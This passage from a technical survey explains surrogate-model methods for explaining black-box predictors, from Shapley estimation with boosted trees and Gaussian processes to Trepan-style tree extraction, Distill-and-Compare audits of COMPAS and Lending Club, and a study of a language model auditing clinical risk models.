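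The choice of s matters a good deal. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) reimplements LEMNA with three components and 500 samples per explanation. It sets s to 10,000 for two systems whose features have no order, which effectively removes the constraint, and to 0.001 for two systems that process sequences. With the smaller value, no two weights in a component can differ by more than 0.001, so the explanation depends on ranking nearly equal numbers.

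### Boosted trees

A regression tree first separates masks that keep "prize" from masks that remove it, then splits each group on another word. Each final group, or *leaf*, holds one predicted output. *Gradient boosting* adds up many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors of the previous ones. The training data are the same pairs of mask and output that LIME uses.

A tree that splits on all three words of the spam email has depth three and eight leaves, one for each mask, so it can store all eight outputs exactly. The extra 0.24 raises the value of only the leaf where all three words are present.

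Trees also allow exact Shapley values at little cost. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write a tree as a sum over its leaves. Take a leaf with value c that a mask reaches if it keeps r particular parts and removes ℓ others. If the parts arrive in random order, a required part turns the leaf on when it arrives after all the other required parts and before any of the excluded ones. An excluded part turns the leaf off when it arrives after all the required parts and before the other excluded ones. Counting the orders gives the leaf's contribution to the Shapley values:

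- for each part that the leaf requires, +c · (r − 1)! · ℓ! / (r + ℓ)!
- for each part that the leaf excludes, −c · r! · (ℓ − 1)! / (r + ℓ)!

In the spam tree, the leaf for "prize" and "claim" without "today" has the value 0.70. It adds 0.70/6 to the scores of "prize" and "claim" and subtracts 0.70/3 from the score of "today". Summed over all eight leaves, the scores are 0.58, 0.18 and 0.08, the exact Shapley values. For a larger input, the calculation still takes one pass over the leaves instead of evaluating 2^d masks. An ensemble is no harder to explain, because the Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of their Shapley values.

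*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) uses this recipe unchanged to divide credit for a text-to-image model's output among the people who supplied its training pictures, so the "parts" are contributors. It fits boosted trees to the scores of sampled groups of contributors, then runs TreeSHAP, which computes the trees' Shapley values exactly. The paper notes that the remaining error in this second step comes from the trees' errors in predicting the scores of unsampled groups.

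### Correcting the surrogate's error

More queries may not eliminate that error. If the target is not a tree ensemble of the permitted size, even the best such ensemble differs from it. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) states more generally that if a surrogate comes from the wrong class of functions, its Shapley values may differ from the target's even after unlimited queries.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, remove this bias by estimating the Shapley values of the error. Because Shapley values add up across functions,

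φ_i(f) = φ_i(g) + φ_i(f − g).

The first term on the right comes exactly from the trees. The second is an average over masks, which sampling can estimate:

φ̃_i = φ_i(g) + (1/m) · Σ_S [f(S) − g(S)] · w_i(S) / D(S).

The sum runs over m sampled masks, and D(S) is the probability of drawing the mask that keeps the set S. The weight of that mask in the Shapley formula, w_i(S), is 1/[d · (d − 1 choose |S| − 1)] if S contains part i, and −1/[d · (d − 1 choose |S|)] if it does not. Dividing by D(S) compensates for drawing some masks more often than others, so the sum is right on average.

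The correction can be applied to the spam filter with the equally weighted linear fit as g, whose weights were 0.56, 0.16 and 0.06. Its errors f − g are 0.06 on the empty email, 0 on each single word, −0.06 on each pair and 0.12 on the full email. For "prize", the masks that keep the word contribute 0.12/3 − 0.06/6 − 0.06/6 = 0.02, and the masks that remove it contribute −0.06/3 + 0.06/3 = 0. Adding 0.02 to the weight of 0.56 gives 0.58, the exact Shapley value. The other two words also gain 0.02 each, which brings their scores to 0.18 and 0.08. A surrogate that misses the interaction can therefore still lead to the right Shapley values after correction.

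The correction is exact when computed from all eight masks but noisy when estimated from a sample of them. The noise depends on the squared errors [f(S) − g(S)]², whereas it would depend on f(S)² if the Shapley values were estimated directly in the same way. In the example, the errors never exceed 0.12, while the outputs reach 0.94. The surrogate therefore reduces the noise, and a poor one makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

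This holds only if g is fitted on different samples from those used to compute the correction. A boosted ensemble fits its own training masks more closely than new ones, so its errors on them are too small and the correction is too weak. Witter and colleagues therefore split the samples into ten groups, fit ten surrogates that each omit one group, correct each surrogate on its omitted group, and average the results. Using all the samples for both purposes ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster with trees, but the error was typically 1.8 times as large.

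They tested the method, with trees as the surrogate, on eight data sets and allowed 40 queries per feature. The mean squared error, relative to the size of the true Shapley values, was 0.000135. The alternatives did worse:

- Permutation SHAP, which adds features in random orders and averages their contributions, had 11 times the error.
- Kernel SHAP had 6.5 times the error.
- Leverage SHAP, which improves on Kernel SHAP's choice of masks, had 3.4 times the error.

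These averages combine very different results. On the Adult census data, the trees' error was 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, while on a set of real-estate prices Leverage SHAP was slightly more accurate. For data sets with 30 or more features, the researchers used a random forest as the target because they could not otherwise compute the true values. A tree surrogate has a natural advantage in imitating a forest. The Adult result is stronger evidence because the targets for data sets with fewer features, including Adult, were neural networks.

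The method also needs enough queries to train the trees. With about five or fewer queries per feature, Kernel SHAP is more accurate because its simple linear model suits such limited data better than flexible trees do.

### Finding interactions

Even if the trees capture the interaction well, exact Shapley values don't show it, because they give each word a single score. To see it, an investigator needs scores for sets of words.

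*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the two words together and removing "never" turns the sentence into a complaint. Scoring every possible set of words is infeasible for long inputs, since a text of 100 words has 161,700 sets of three words and about 75 million sets of five.

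SPEX relies on the *Fourier representation* of a function of masks, which writes the output as

f(S) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|.

Each set T of parts has one coefficient, F(T). It is added if the mask keeps an even number of the parts in T and subtracted if the mask keeps an odd number. The coefficients for the spam filter are as follows.

| Set T | Coefficient F(T) |
|---|---|
| no words | 0.43 |
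| prize | −0.28 |
| claim | −0.08 |
| today | −0.03 |
| each of the three pairs | 0.03 |
| all three words | −0.03 |

Linear weights and Shapley values can both be computed from these coefficients. Multiplying each single-word coefficient by −2 gives the weights of the equally weighted linear fit, which are 0.56, 0.16 and 0.06. The Shapley value of part i is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over the odd-sized sets T that contain i. For "prize", this is −2 · (−0.28 − 0.03/3) = 0.58.

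Kang and colleagues assume that only a few coefficients are large, as experiments with language models suggest. They choose masks by a formula that divides the coefficients into 256 groups, and they calculate the sum of each group from the target's answers. Most groups contain at most one large coefficient. To identify the set of parts it belongs to, they flip the same parts in every mask, from on to off or off to on, and repeat the queries. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped parts. They do this with different patterns of flipped parts, taken from an error-correcting code like those that protect data on a noisy line, so they can identify the set from the sequence of signs even if a few signs are wrong.

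The method handles inputs of about 1,000 parts, and its queries can all run in parallel because the masks are fixed in advance. At the settings Kang and colleagues chose, it needs roughly 3 · 256 · 5 · log d queries for an input of d parts. For 100 parts, that is about 20,000 queries, which is too many for a large commercial model.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using the fact that when a set of words has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. In two tasks, dropping one word from an important set left another important set more than 80% of the time. The spam filter has this property, since the triple's coefficient is no larger than that of any word or pair inside it. Boosted trees learn such hierarchies easily, because a tree that has split on "prize" and "claim" needs only one more split to add "today".

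1. Draw masks uniformly at random and query the target with each.
2. Fit boosted trees to the masks and outputs, choosing the settings by cross-validation.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, and keep only the largest. About 200 were enough in the tasks that Butler and colleagues examined.
4. If it lowers the cross-validation error, refit the coefficients that remain to the target's original answers by regression.

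ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same quality of fit on a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning task. Butler and colleagues also compared it with the lasso, the sparse linear regression that LIME uses to choose its features. They measured each surrogate's fidelity, which they call faithfulness, as the share of the variation in the target's outputs on 1,000 new random masks that it could reproduce. ProxySPEX did better than the lasso even with few queries, and its lead grew with more queries. The lasso's fit stopped improving, as expected for a model without interactions.

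In a second test, Butler and colleagues removed the words that each surrogate ranked as most influential and measured the change in the target's output. Removing the words ranked highest by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those ranked highest by the lasso.

The method has two weak points. One is an interaction without a hierarchy, in which words affect the output together but not individually. Suppose an output is high when exactly one of two words is present. Splitting the masks on either word alone leaves two groups with the same average, so a tree that grows one split at a time gains nothing from the first split. In simulations, Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did poorly on functions of this kind.

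The other is discarding small coefficients. Keeping only the three largest in the spam example would remove every set that contains "today" and reduce the word's score from 0.08 to zero. Lu and colleagues avoid this step for that reason.

ProxySHAP, a method by Thies and colleagues, obtains the interaction scores directly from the leaves of the trees, in time proportional to the number of nodes. Extracting Fourier coefficients can take time proportional to 4^h for a tree of depth h, which is about a million at depth ten. On 54 tabular, image, text and graph data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and than KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of Kernel SHAP to interactions.

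ProxySHAP can add the correction that Witter and colleagues devised, but for interactions the correction can make the estimates worse. Its variance grows as d^(k−1)/m, where d is the number of parts in the input, k is the size of the largest set considered, and m is the number of queries. For sets of three among 100 parts, m would have to be much larger than 10,000 to keep the variance small. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. For longer inputs, an investigator usually has to accept the surrogate's bias or make a great many queries.

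### Choosing the next query

All these methods fix their sampling scheme before querying the target. If the first hundred outputs suggest that most words in a document are irrelevant, the next hundred masks will still vary them all. In *ShaplEIG*, Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) choose each query based on the earlier outputs.

ShaplEIG's surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the output for every mask and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It assumes that similar masks produce similar outputs. Identical masks have full similarity, and each part j on which two masks differ multiplies their similarity by a number β_j between 0 and 1. If β_j is close to 1, part j hardly affects the output. Since Shapley values are weighted sums of outputs, a formula converts uncertainty about the outputs into uncertainty about the Shapley values. ShaplEIG queries the mask that should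 most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, updates the surrogate, and repeats.

For fixed values of β, a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on which masks the investigator has queried, not on what the target returned. ShaplEIG adapts its choice of queries to the target's answers only by re-estimating β from them, so that later queries concentrate on the parts that seem to matter.

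Rundel and colleagues compared it with Kernel SHAP, Leverage SHAP, permutation sampling and the corrected trees on 15 tasks, with at most 512 queries. It was the most accurate overall and fell behind only over short stretches. Always querying the mask with the most uncertain output often did worse than choosing masks at random. A very uncertain output can have little effect on the Shapley values.

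The drawback is computing time, since one run of 2,048 queries could take 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version, based on the fact that only sets with an odd number of members affect Shapley values. This version queries every mask S together with its complement, the mask that keeps exactly the parts that S removes, and models half the difference between the two outputs. The constant and all the even-sized sets cancel, and there are half as many data points to fit. It also re-estimates the β values only when the number of queries reaches a power of two.

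ShapleyOG was 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG across 15 tasks, with nearly the same average error. For a model with 101 features, computation time excluding queries fell from 18 hours to less than a minute. If each query takes a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG is more accurate than any non-adaptive method in the comparison given the same total time. At a hundredth of a second per query, the method from "An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values", which fits a polynomial with only odd-sized sets, is faster.

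Most large models take longer than a tenth of a second to answer, so the adaptive approach suits them. But the comparison assumes that queries run one after another. A user who can send hundreds at once would finish a fixed list of masks much sooner, while an adaptive method must wait for each pair of answers before choosing the next queries.

### Neural students

The methods so far work on parts that someone has chosen, such as image segments. A neural student can take the whole image as input, and backpropagation through the student then gives a gradient for every pixel. DAX, the method of Bhattacharya and colleagues, uses this approach.

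For each picture x to be explained, DAX creates 6,000 copies x_i with random segments blanked out and records the target's probability for the class of interest. It then trains two small networks together. The mask network M has two convolutional layers and gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. The student g receives the picture after multiplication by those values and has to reproduce the target's output. The main term of the loss is

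Σ_i γ_i · [ f(x_i) − g( x_i ⊙ M(x_i) ) ]²,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and γ_i is larger for copies closer to the original.

This term alone allows a useless solution, in which M sets every pixel of the mask to 1 and the student alone learns to match the target. The first version of DAX prevents this by penalizing the total size of the mask. A later version discourages the student from matching the target when it receives only the pixels the mask hides, which worked better. Training converges in fewer than ten passes over the copies. After training, the student is no longer needed, and the explanation is the original picture multiplied by its mask.

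Bhattacharya and colleagues tested DAX on photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, where people have outlined the objects. They measured overlap as the area shared by the explanation and the outlined object, divided by their combined area. The target models were the convolutional network ResNet-101 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They also ran the deletion test, in which a lower score is better, on the black-box methods.

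| Method | Access | Overlap, ResNet-101 | Overlap, vision transformer | Deletion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAX | Black-box | 36.9% | 34.1% | 0.298 | 0.302 |
| RISE | Black-box | 33.7% | 31.1% | 0.323 | 0.332 |
| LIME | Black-box | 29.2% | 26.8% | 0.335 | 0.340 |
| SHAP | Black-box | 22.4% | 19.3% | 0.341 | 0.361 |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | 34.5% | 20.6% | – | – |
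| GradCAM++ | White-box | 39.7% | 10.5% | – | – |

DAX led the black-box methods on every measure. On ResNet-101, GradCAM++ scored higher than DAX, but it combines gradients with the internal feature maps of a convolutional network, which a black-box user cannot obtain. GradCAM++ was not designed for transformers, and its overlap fell sharply on the one tested, while the black-box methods lost only a few points.

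Some of DAX's lead comes from its segments. The results in the table use Segment Anything, a modern segmentation model, to decide which regions to blank out. With an older algorithm, the overlap on the transformer fell from 34.1% to 32.5%. Keeping Segment Anything but using 4,000 queries instead of 6,000 reduced the overlap to 32.9%.

To separate the student's contribution from the mask network's, Bhattacharya and colleagues also trained a student by itself and explained it with LIME. On the transformer the overlap was 26.4%, against 26.8% for LIME applied directly to the target and 32.5% for the version of DAX with the older segments. On ResNet-101 the three figures were 29.1%, 29.2% and 34.7%. Inserting a student between LIME and the target gained nothing. The improvement came from learning the mask and the student together, so a nonlinear surrogate helps only if the method used to explain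 it uses what the surrogate adds.

Overlap with human outlines measures whether an explanation looks right to people (plausibility), not whether it reflects how the classifier made its prediction (faithfulness). If a classifier recognised trains by the rails beneath them, a faithful explanation would mark the rails and score badly, while a method that outlined the most prominent object would score well. Bhattacharya and colleagues reduce this problem by testing mainly on pictures that the target classified correctly, but the target may still have relied on something other than the object in those pictures.

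The results on misclassified pictures are somewhat reassuring. Overlap with the true object fell for every method, and when the target model mistook a soccer ball for a swimsuit, none of the explanations marked the ball. The deletion scores measure faithfulness more directly because they come from the target's own outputs. DAX beats RISE on deletion by 0.025 on ResNet-101 and 0.030 on the transformer.

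### Amortised explainers

DAX trains two new networks for every picture, and the tree methods fit a new ensemble for every input. Making thousands of queries per decision is impractical for a bank that must explain a million decisions. An *amortised explainer* is a network trained once on many inputs, which then produces the attributions for a new input in a single pass.

Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train such a network to output Shapley values. They start from the weighted regression behind Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP solves it afresh for each input, whereas FastSHAP looks for one function φ(x) that solves it for all inputs at once. It minimises the average, over inputs x and masks S drawn according to the Kernel SHAP weights, of

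[ f_x(S) − f_x(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i(x) ]²,

where f_x(S) is the target's output when x keeps only the parts in S. Training adjusts the explainer and needs only the numbers f_x(S) from the target, so black-box access is enough.

Training the explainer doesn't require computing true Shapley values. A single mask provides little information about any one input, but the explainer combines what it learns from similar inputs. Jethani and colleagues report accurate estimates on tabular and image data, produced orders of magnitude faster than by methods that start again for each input.

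The scores for an input should add up to f_x(all) − f_x(∅), but a network's raw outputs will not do so exactly. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) lists two remedies that FastSHAP uses. One adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the gap, and the other divides the gap equally among the parts. Suppose an explainer gives the words of the spam email scores of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. These sum to 0.75 but should sum to 0.84, so each word gains 0.03 and the scores become 0.53, 0.23 and 0.08. The total is now right, but "prize" is still 0.05 too low and "claim" 0.05 too high, so a correct sum is weak evidence that the individual scores are correct.

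L2X, or "learning to explain", which Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, selects features instead of scoring them. One network picks a fixed number of features for each input, such as ten words of a review, and a second network predicts the target's output from those features alone. Training the two together favours selections that carry as much information as possible about the output. As in DAX, the second network supplies gradients that are unavailable from the target.

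Joint training creates a risk that the first network will encode the target's output in its choice of words. If it always picked an early word in positive reviews and a late word in negative ones, the second network could predict the output from the word's position alone. The explanation would then be worthless even though the predictions were excellent. Querying the target with only the selected words would reveal the problem.

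LIME and the tree methods query the target around the input they explain, so the user can measure the surrogate's error there. FastSHAP, an amortised explainer, makes no such queries. It returns scores even for an applicant unlike any in its training data, and if the target's owner updates the model, it still describes the old one. Running a slower method on a random sample of inputs would reveal both problems, using a small fraction of the queries that amortisation saves.

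## Distilling a whole model into a readable one

The explanations so far cover one prediction each. A regulator who wants to know how a lender's model treats applicants in general would have to read a great many of them and work out what they have in common. A global surrogate replaces them with one readable model, fitted to the target's outputs across all the inputs of interest. Three forms are common:

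- A *decision tree* sorts inputs by a series of tests, such as "income below €30,000", and gives one output per leaf.
- A *rule list* is an ordered series of if–then rules, in which the first rule that applies decides the output.
- An *additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values that the curves take for an input.

Each becomes unreadable if it grows too large, and a small one cannot copy a complicated target everywhere.

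### Trees grown from queries

Ordinary tree learning runs short of data because every split divides the training examples. After five levels of even splits, a set of 1,000 leaves about 31 per branch, too few to choose the next test reliably. A surrogate can avoid this shortage because the target model will label any input the investigator invents. Trepan, the algorithm Craven and Shavlik used to extract trees from neural networks, works as follows.

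1. Label the network's training inputs with the network's own outputs, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf where a further split promises the largest gain in fidelity.
3. Count the examples that reach this leaf. If there are fewer than a preset minimum, generate new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to the leaf, and query the network for their labels.
4. Choose the test that best separates the classes among these examples, and split the leaf in two.
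5. Close a new leaf if almost all its examples have the same label. Otherwise, leave it open for further splitting.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no open leaf remains or the tree reaches its size limit.

In step 2, Trepan scores each leaf by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 5% of them scores 0.02. One that receives 10% and disagrees on 30% scores 0.03, so Trepan splits it first. If the investigator stops the process early, the tree will already have split the leaves that accounted for the most disagreement.

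To generate inputs in step 3, Trepan estimates each feature's distribution from the training data and samples each feature independently, within the limits set by the path. This ignores correlations between features and can produce unlikely combinations. Trepan reduces the problem by estimating new distributions from the training examples that reach a branch, and using them if they differ enough from those higher in the tree.

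Trepan's tests can also combine several conditions. An *m-of-n* test passes if at least m of n conditions hold, for example at least two of "missed a payment", "income below €30,000" and "moved in the past year". A tree that tests one condition at a time needs five tests to express this example.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also query the target with new inputs at every branch, but generate those inputs differently. They first fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs. Features are independent within each component, but the components can differ, so one might represent young people with low incomes and another older people with higher incomes. The tests on the path to a branch confine each feature to an interval. The algorithm computes how much of each component falls inside these intervals and picks a component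 with probability proportional to that amount. It then draws each feature from that component's normal distribution, cut off at the ends of the feature's interval, so every sample reaches the branch.

Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed an older method, *born-again trees*, in 1996. It uses rejection sampling, which draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach a given branch. If one input in 1,000 reaches a branch, collecting 1,000 examples there takes about a million draws, so deep branches get little new data.

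Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of samples per branch increases, their tree converges to the one the same procedure would build with unlimited samples. The theorem covers only sampling error. The ideal tree has a fixed size, so it can still differ from the target model however many queries the investigator makes.

The practical benefit is stability. One experiment extracted ten trees from the same random forest, which predicted diabetes risk. With 2,000 samples per branch, 52% of corresponding nodes had the same test, against 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000, the figures were 67% and 25%. Even then, a third of the tests changed between runs, so an investigator should not attach much meaning to any single test.

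Fidelity also improved. Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, a standard tree learner, on three medical classification data sets, using a forest and a neural network as targets for each. They measured fidelity by the F1 score, which is 1 when the tree and its target agree completely. The gain over CART ranged from 0.003 on the skin disease data to 0.082 on the prostate cancer data, the smallest set, with 97 patients.

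### What readers learn from a tree

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could use the result. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a 31-node tree and a shorter rule list, both extracted from the diabetes forest. One question required noticing that only part of the model applied to patients on arthritis medication. Using the tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% using the rule list. The number of lines is a poor measure of readability because rules in a list depend on the ones before them. The fifth rule, for example, applies only to people whom the first four have missed, so a reader has to keep all four in mind.

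The tree also led to a discovery about the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classed those with a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection as low risk. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known link to diabetes, and suggested that they indicate a recent visit to a doctor, who may have recommended preventive measures. A hospital that relied on the forest might withdraw preventive care from the patients that care was helping.

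Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the effect was present in both the forest and the data. A ranking of features for the whole data set would not have shown it. The diagnoses in that part of the tree mattered only within this group of patients, so none of them was among the forest's 40 most influential features. For example, the correlation between "abdominal pain" and high risk was 0.008 among all patients and −0.098 in this group.

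Like most tree learners, both algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose one test at a time and never revisit it. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that some solvers find the best possible tree or rule list of a given size. An investigator can use these solvers to build surrogates by replacing the true labels with the target's outputs. The solvers need much more computation than greedy learners, and some handle only a small number of features.

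### Comparing scores with outcomes

Trepan and its successors must query the target model on invented inputs. Companies that sell risk scores often refuse such access, but records of past scores may be available. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) needs no live queries because it uses a data set that contains some features of each person, the score the black box gave them, and what happened to them afterwards.

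They train two additive models on the same people and the same features. The *mimic model* predicts the score, so it is a surrogate. The *outcome model* predicts the real outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Both have the form

h_0 + Σ_i h_i(x_i) + Σ_{i≠j} h_ij(x_i, x_j),

in which each h_i is a curve for one feature and each h_ij is a surface for a pair. The researchers build the curves from many short trees, so they can take almost any shape.

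The additive form makes the two models comparable because each has a curve for age, and we can subtract the outcome model's curve from that of the model distilled from the black box. Where the difference is positive, the black box assigns more risk to that age than the outcomes justify. Two decision trees can't always be compared this way, since they may begin with different tests and have no parts in common.

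The subtraction is meaningful only if both models use the same scale. Some scores are not proportional to risk. For example, with the Chicago police's score for involvement in a shooting, the observed risk barely changed for scores up to about 350 and then rose sharply. Tan and colleagues therefore first transform such scores with an increasing function to make them linear in the log-odds of the outcome, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for an outcome with probability p.

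They then test whether a difference could be noise. They train both models repeatedly on different subsets of the data and compute a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the curves at each value of a feature:

difference ± 1.96 · √(Var(mimic) + Var(outcome) − 2·Cov(mimic, outcome)).

The calculation includes the covariance because both models use data on the same people, so part of their error is shared and cancels. Each interval applies to one value, such as age 50, not to the whole curve, so a reader who scans the curve for gaps should expect to find a few by chance.

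Two scores with known inputs served as a check. One was a simple formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police carries a weapon, which adds 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances. The mimic model recovered these numbers and gave every other feature zero. For the Chicago score, the police said their model used eight of the 16 features in the released data, not including race or sex. The mimic's curves were flat for exactly the other eight.

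### COMPAS and Lending Club

COMPAS is a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and outcomes for people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. On these data, Tan and colleagues found that the mimic and outcome models agreed about the effect of previous offences and, between the ages of 20 and 70, about the effect of age. They disagreed in four places:

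- At 18 and 19, the score assigns low risk, whereas in the outcomes the youngest defendants appear to have the highest risk.
- Above 70, the two curves differ by more than their confidence intervals allow.
- The score assigns African Americans more risk than the outcomes justify, and white defendants less.
- The score assigns women more risk than the outcomes justify, and men less.

Some of these groups are small. Only 3% of the people in the data were aged 18 to 20, and 0.5% were over 70. Tan and colleagues note that the outcomes may also be biased because of historical discrimination against African Americans. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, recorded reoffending overstates that group's risk, and the comparison understates the bias in the score.

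More seriously, the mimic model copies COMPAS poorly. Its typical error was 2.0 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If scores were spread evenly over that scale, always guessing the average would give an error of about 2.9. A linear model and a random forest did no better than the additive model, so the error came from the data rather than the form of the surrogate. Adding data on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

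Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used features missing from ProPublica's data, and tested this by comparing the errors of the mimic model and the outcome model. Suppose a score takes account of whether a person has a job, which predicts reoffending but is not recorded in the data. Both models will then make large errors on the people for whom employment matters most, so their errors should be positively correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, and zero or very close to it for the other three scores in the study.

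The test can detect a missing feature only if that feature both influences the score and predicts the outcome. It would not detect, for example, that a score penalised people for an unrecorded trait that does not predict the outcome.

The result weakens the finding about race. If an unrecorded feature that COMPAS uses is more common among African Americans, the mimic model will attribute part of that feature's effect to race. The data would still show that African Americans receive higher risk scores than their recorded outcomes warrant, given the features available, but not that race or a proxy for it was an input. Tan and colleagues deliberately include race and sex, even for scores that do not use them as inputs, because a model can learn the same bias from correlated features such as income.

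The audit of Lending Club, an online lender, is more reliable because the company published its own ratings of loans together with their outcomes, and the test found no sign of missing features. On loans from 2007 to 2011, the outcome model showed that having a mortgage raised the risk of default much more in 2007 and 2008, during the subprime crisis, than later. The mimic model showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender may have updated its model cautiously and with a delay. They did not have to suspect an interaction between mortgages and year beforehand, because the additive models include every pair of features that turns out to matter.

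An investigator who has only records cannot change one feature of a person and see how the score changes, or collect more examples where the data is sparse. For defendants over 70 in Broward County, Trepan would have generated new examples and queried the target model, but Tan and colleagues had to accept a wide confidence interval.

### Surrogates written by a language model

A person normally chooses the form of a surrogate and writes the code that fits it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, do both, and planted errors for it to find.

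They used the records of 19,435 stroke patients from an international trial. For each of two outcomes (death, and death or dependency, within six months), they trained a logistic regression, an additive model, boosted trees and a neural network. From each of these eight clean models they derived three flawed copies, which made 32 models to audit. The flaws were of three kinds:

- The model predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with a certain visual deficit. The error was 1.0 in log-odds, enough to turn a risk of 50% into 27%.
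- The effect of an established risk factor, such as age, ran in the wrong direction.
- The risk jumped up or down by 1.0 in log-odds at an arbitrary value, such as a blood pressure of 159.

GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, without knowing which were flawed. Its only tool ran code it wrote and returned the audited model's predictions for any inputs it chose. It had to return a formula that reproduced the model as a sum of linear terms, products of two features, and "hinge" terms that take effect above a threshold. It also had to list the model's problems in a form a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run.

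The language model's formulas reproduced on average 97.6% of the variation in the target's log-odds on later patients (an R² of 0.976). For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted the kind of additive formula an analyst might choose, with two interactions, which reached 0.959. The language model's formula was more faithful for 28 of the 32 target models. Neural networks were the hardest to reproduce, with an R² of 0.941 for the language model's formulas and 0.925 for the additive ones.

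It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversed risk factors.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. They wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, and they gave it a list of risk factors with their correct directions, which the language model had to supply from its own knowledge. The main reason to prefer a language model to a script is that it might detect kinds of flaw nobody had specified, but the experiment does not test this because the prompt listed the three kinds to report.

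### False alarms

The audits also reported many problems that nobody had planted. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 655 (60%) failed the preset check, which for subgroups and jumps required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. They then sorted the failures by what the target actually did.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
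|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Present only for some patients (at least 5%) | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most failures were therefore accurate descriptions of unimportant details. Nearly all the reports in the second row were of small jumps in the boosted trees and additive models, whose outputs consist of steps by construction. The median jump was 0.15, which changes a risk of 50% by less than four percentage points. Liu and Yang defined these categories after seeing the results, and they set no minimum size for the second.

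When the language model found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 runs. This ranking helps only an auditor who already knows that the target model is flawed. On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs still reported at least one problem, and in 11 of those the first problem listed did not exist. Each reported problem is a claim about the target's outputs, so a program can test it with further queries before anyone acts on it.

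A surrogate that copies the target well also copies what the target has learned by accident. The language model flagged 601 relationships in the clean models as medically unexpected, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

### Whether the weights would have helped

Liu and Yang repeated the audit on the two clean neural networks, this time with the networks' weights loaded into the tool. The average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone. Two networks are little evidence, but Liu and Yang had compared the two kinds of access more thoroughly shortly before.

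In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients and planted a known relationship in some of them, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. With a tool for running code, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It was as accurate in the 18 runs where the tool returned only predictions as in those where the tool also gave access to the weights. Six of those 18 runs used networks with no planted relationship. GPT-6 Astra also found a subgroup whose deaths were under-recorded in the training data, in all three runs with predictions only and all three with the weights as well.

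Having the weights but no way to run code gave much worse results. GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights correctly from the numbers in its prompt, but at 3,457 weights it recovered the interaction in only one of three runs. In the failed runs, it correctly worked out the gradient at one typical patient but extended it to all patients, and a tangent at one point is a poor surrogate for the whole model.

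These networks had at most 20 inputs and their outputs varied smoothly, so a few thousand well-chosen queries could cover most of their behavior. The tool also set no limit on the number of inputs per call. Liu and Yang mention a study of radiotherapy-planning networks in which a language model with few queries and no code did worse than one that read the weights. Their results therefore do not contradict Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is insufficient for auditing large systems, which have far too many possible inputs to cover.

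### Fidelity against readability

The language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, including about 25 products of two features, while the analyst's formula had 42 terms. Tripling the length reduced the unexplained variation from 4.1% to 2.4%. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician cannot read a formula this long at a glance, although it can be tested.

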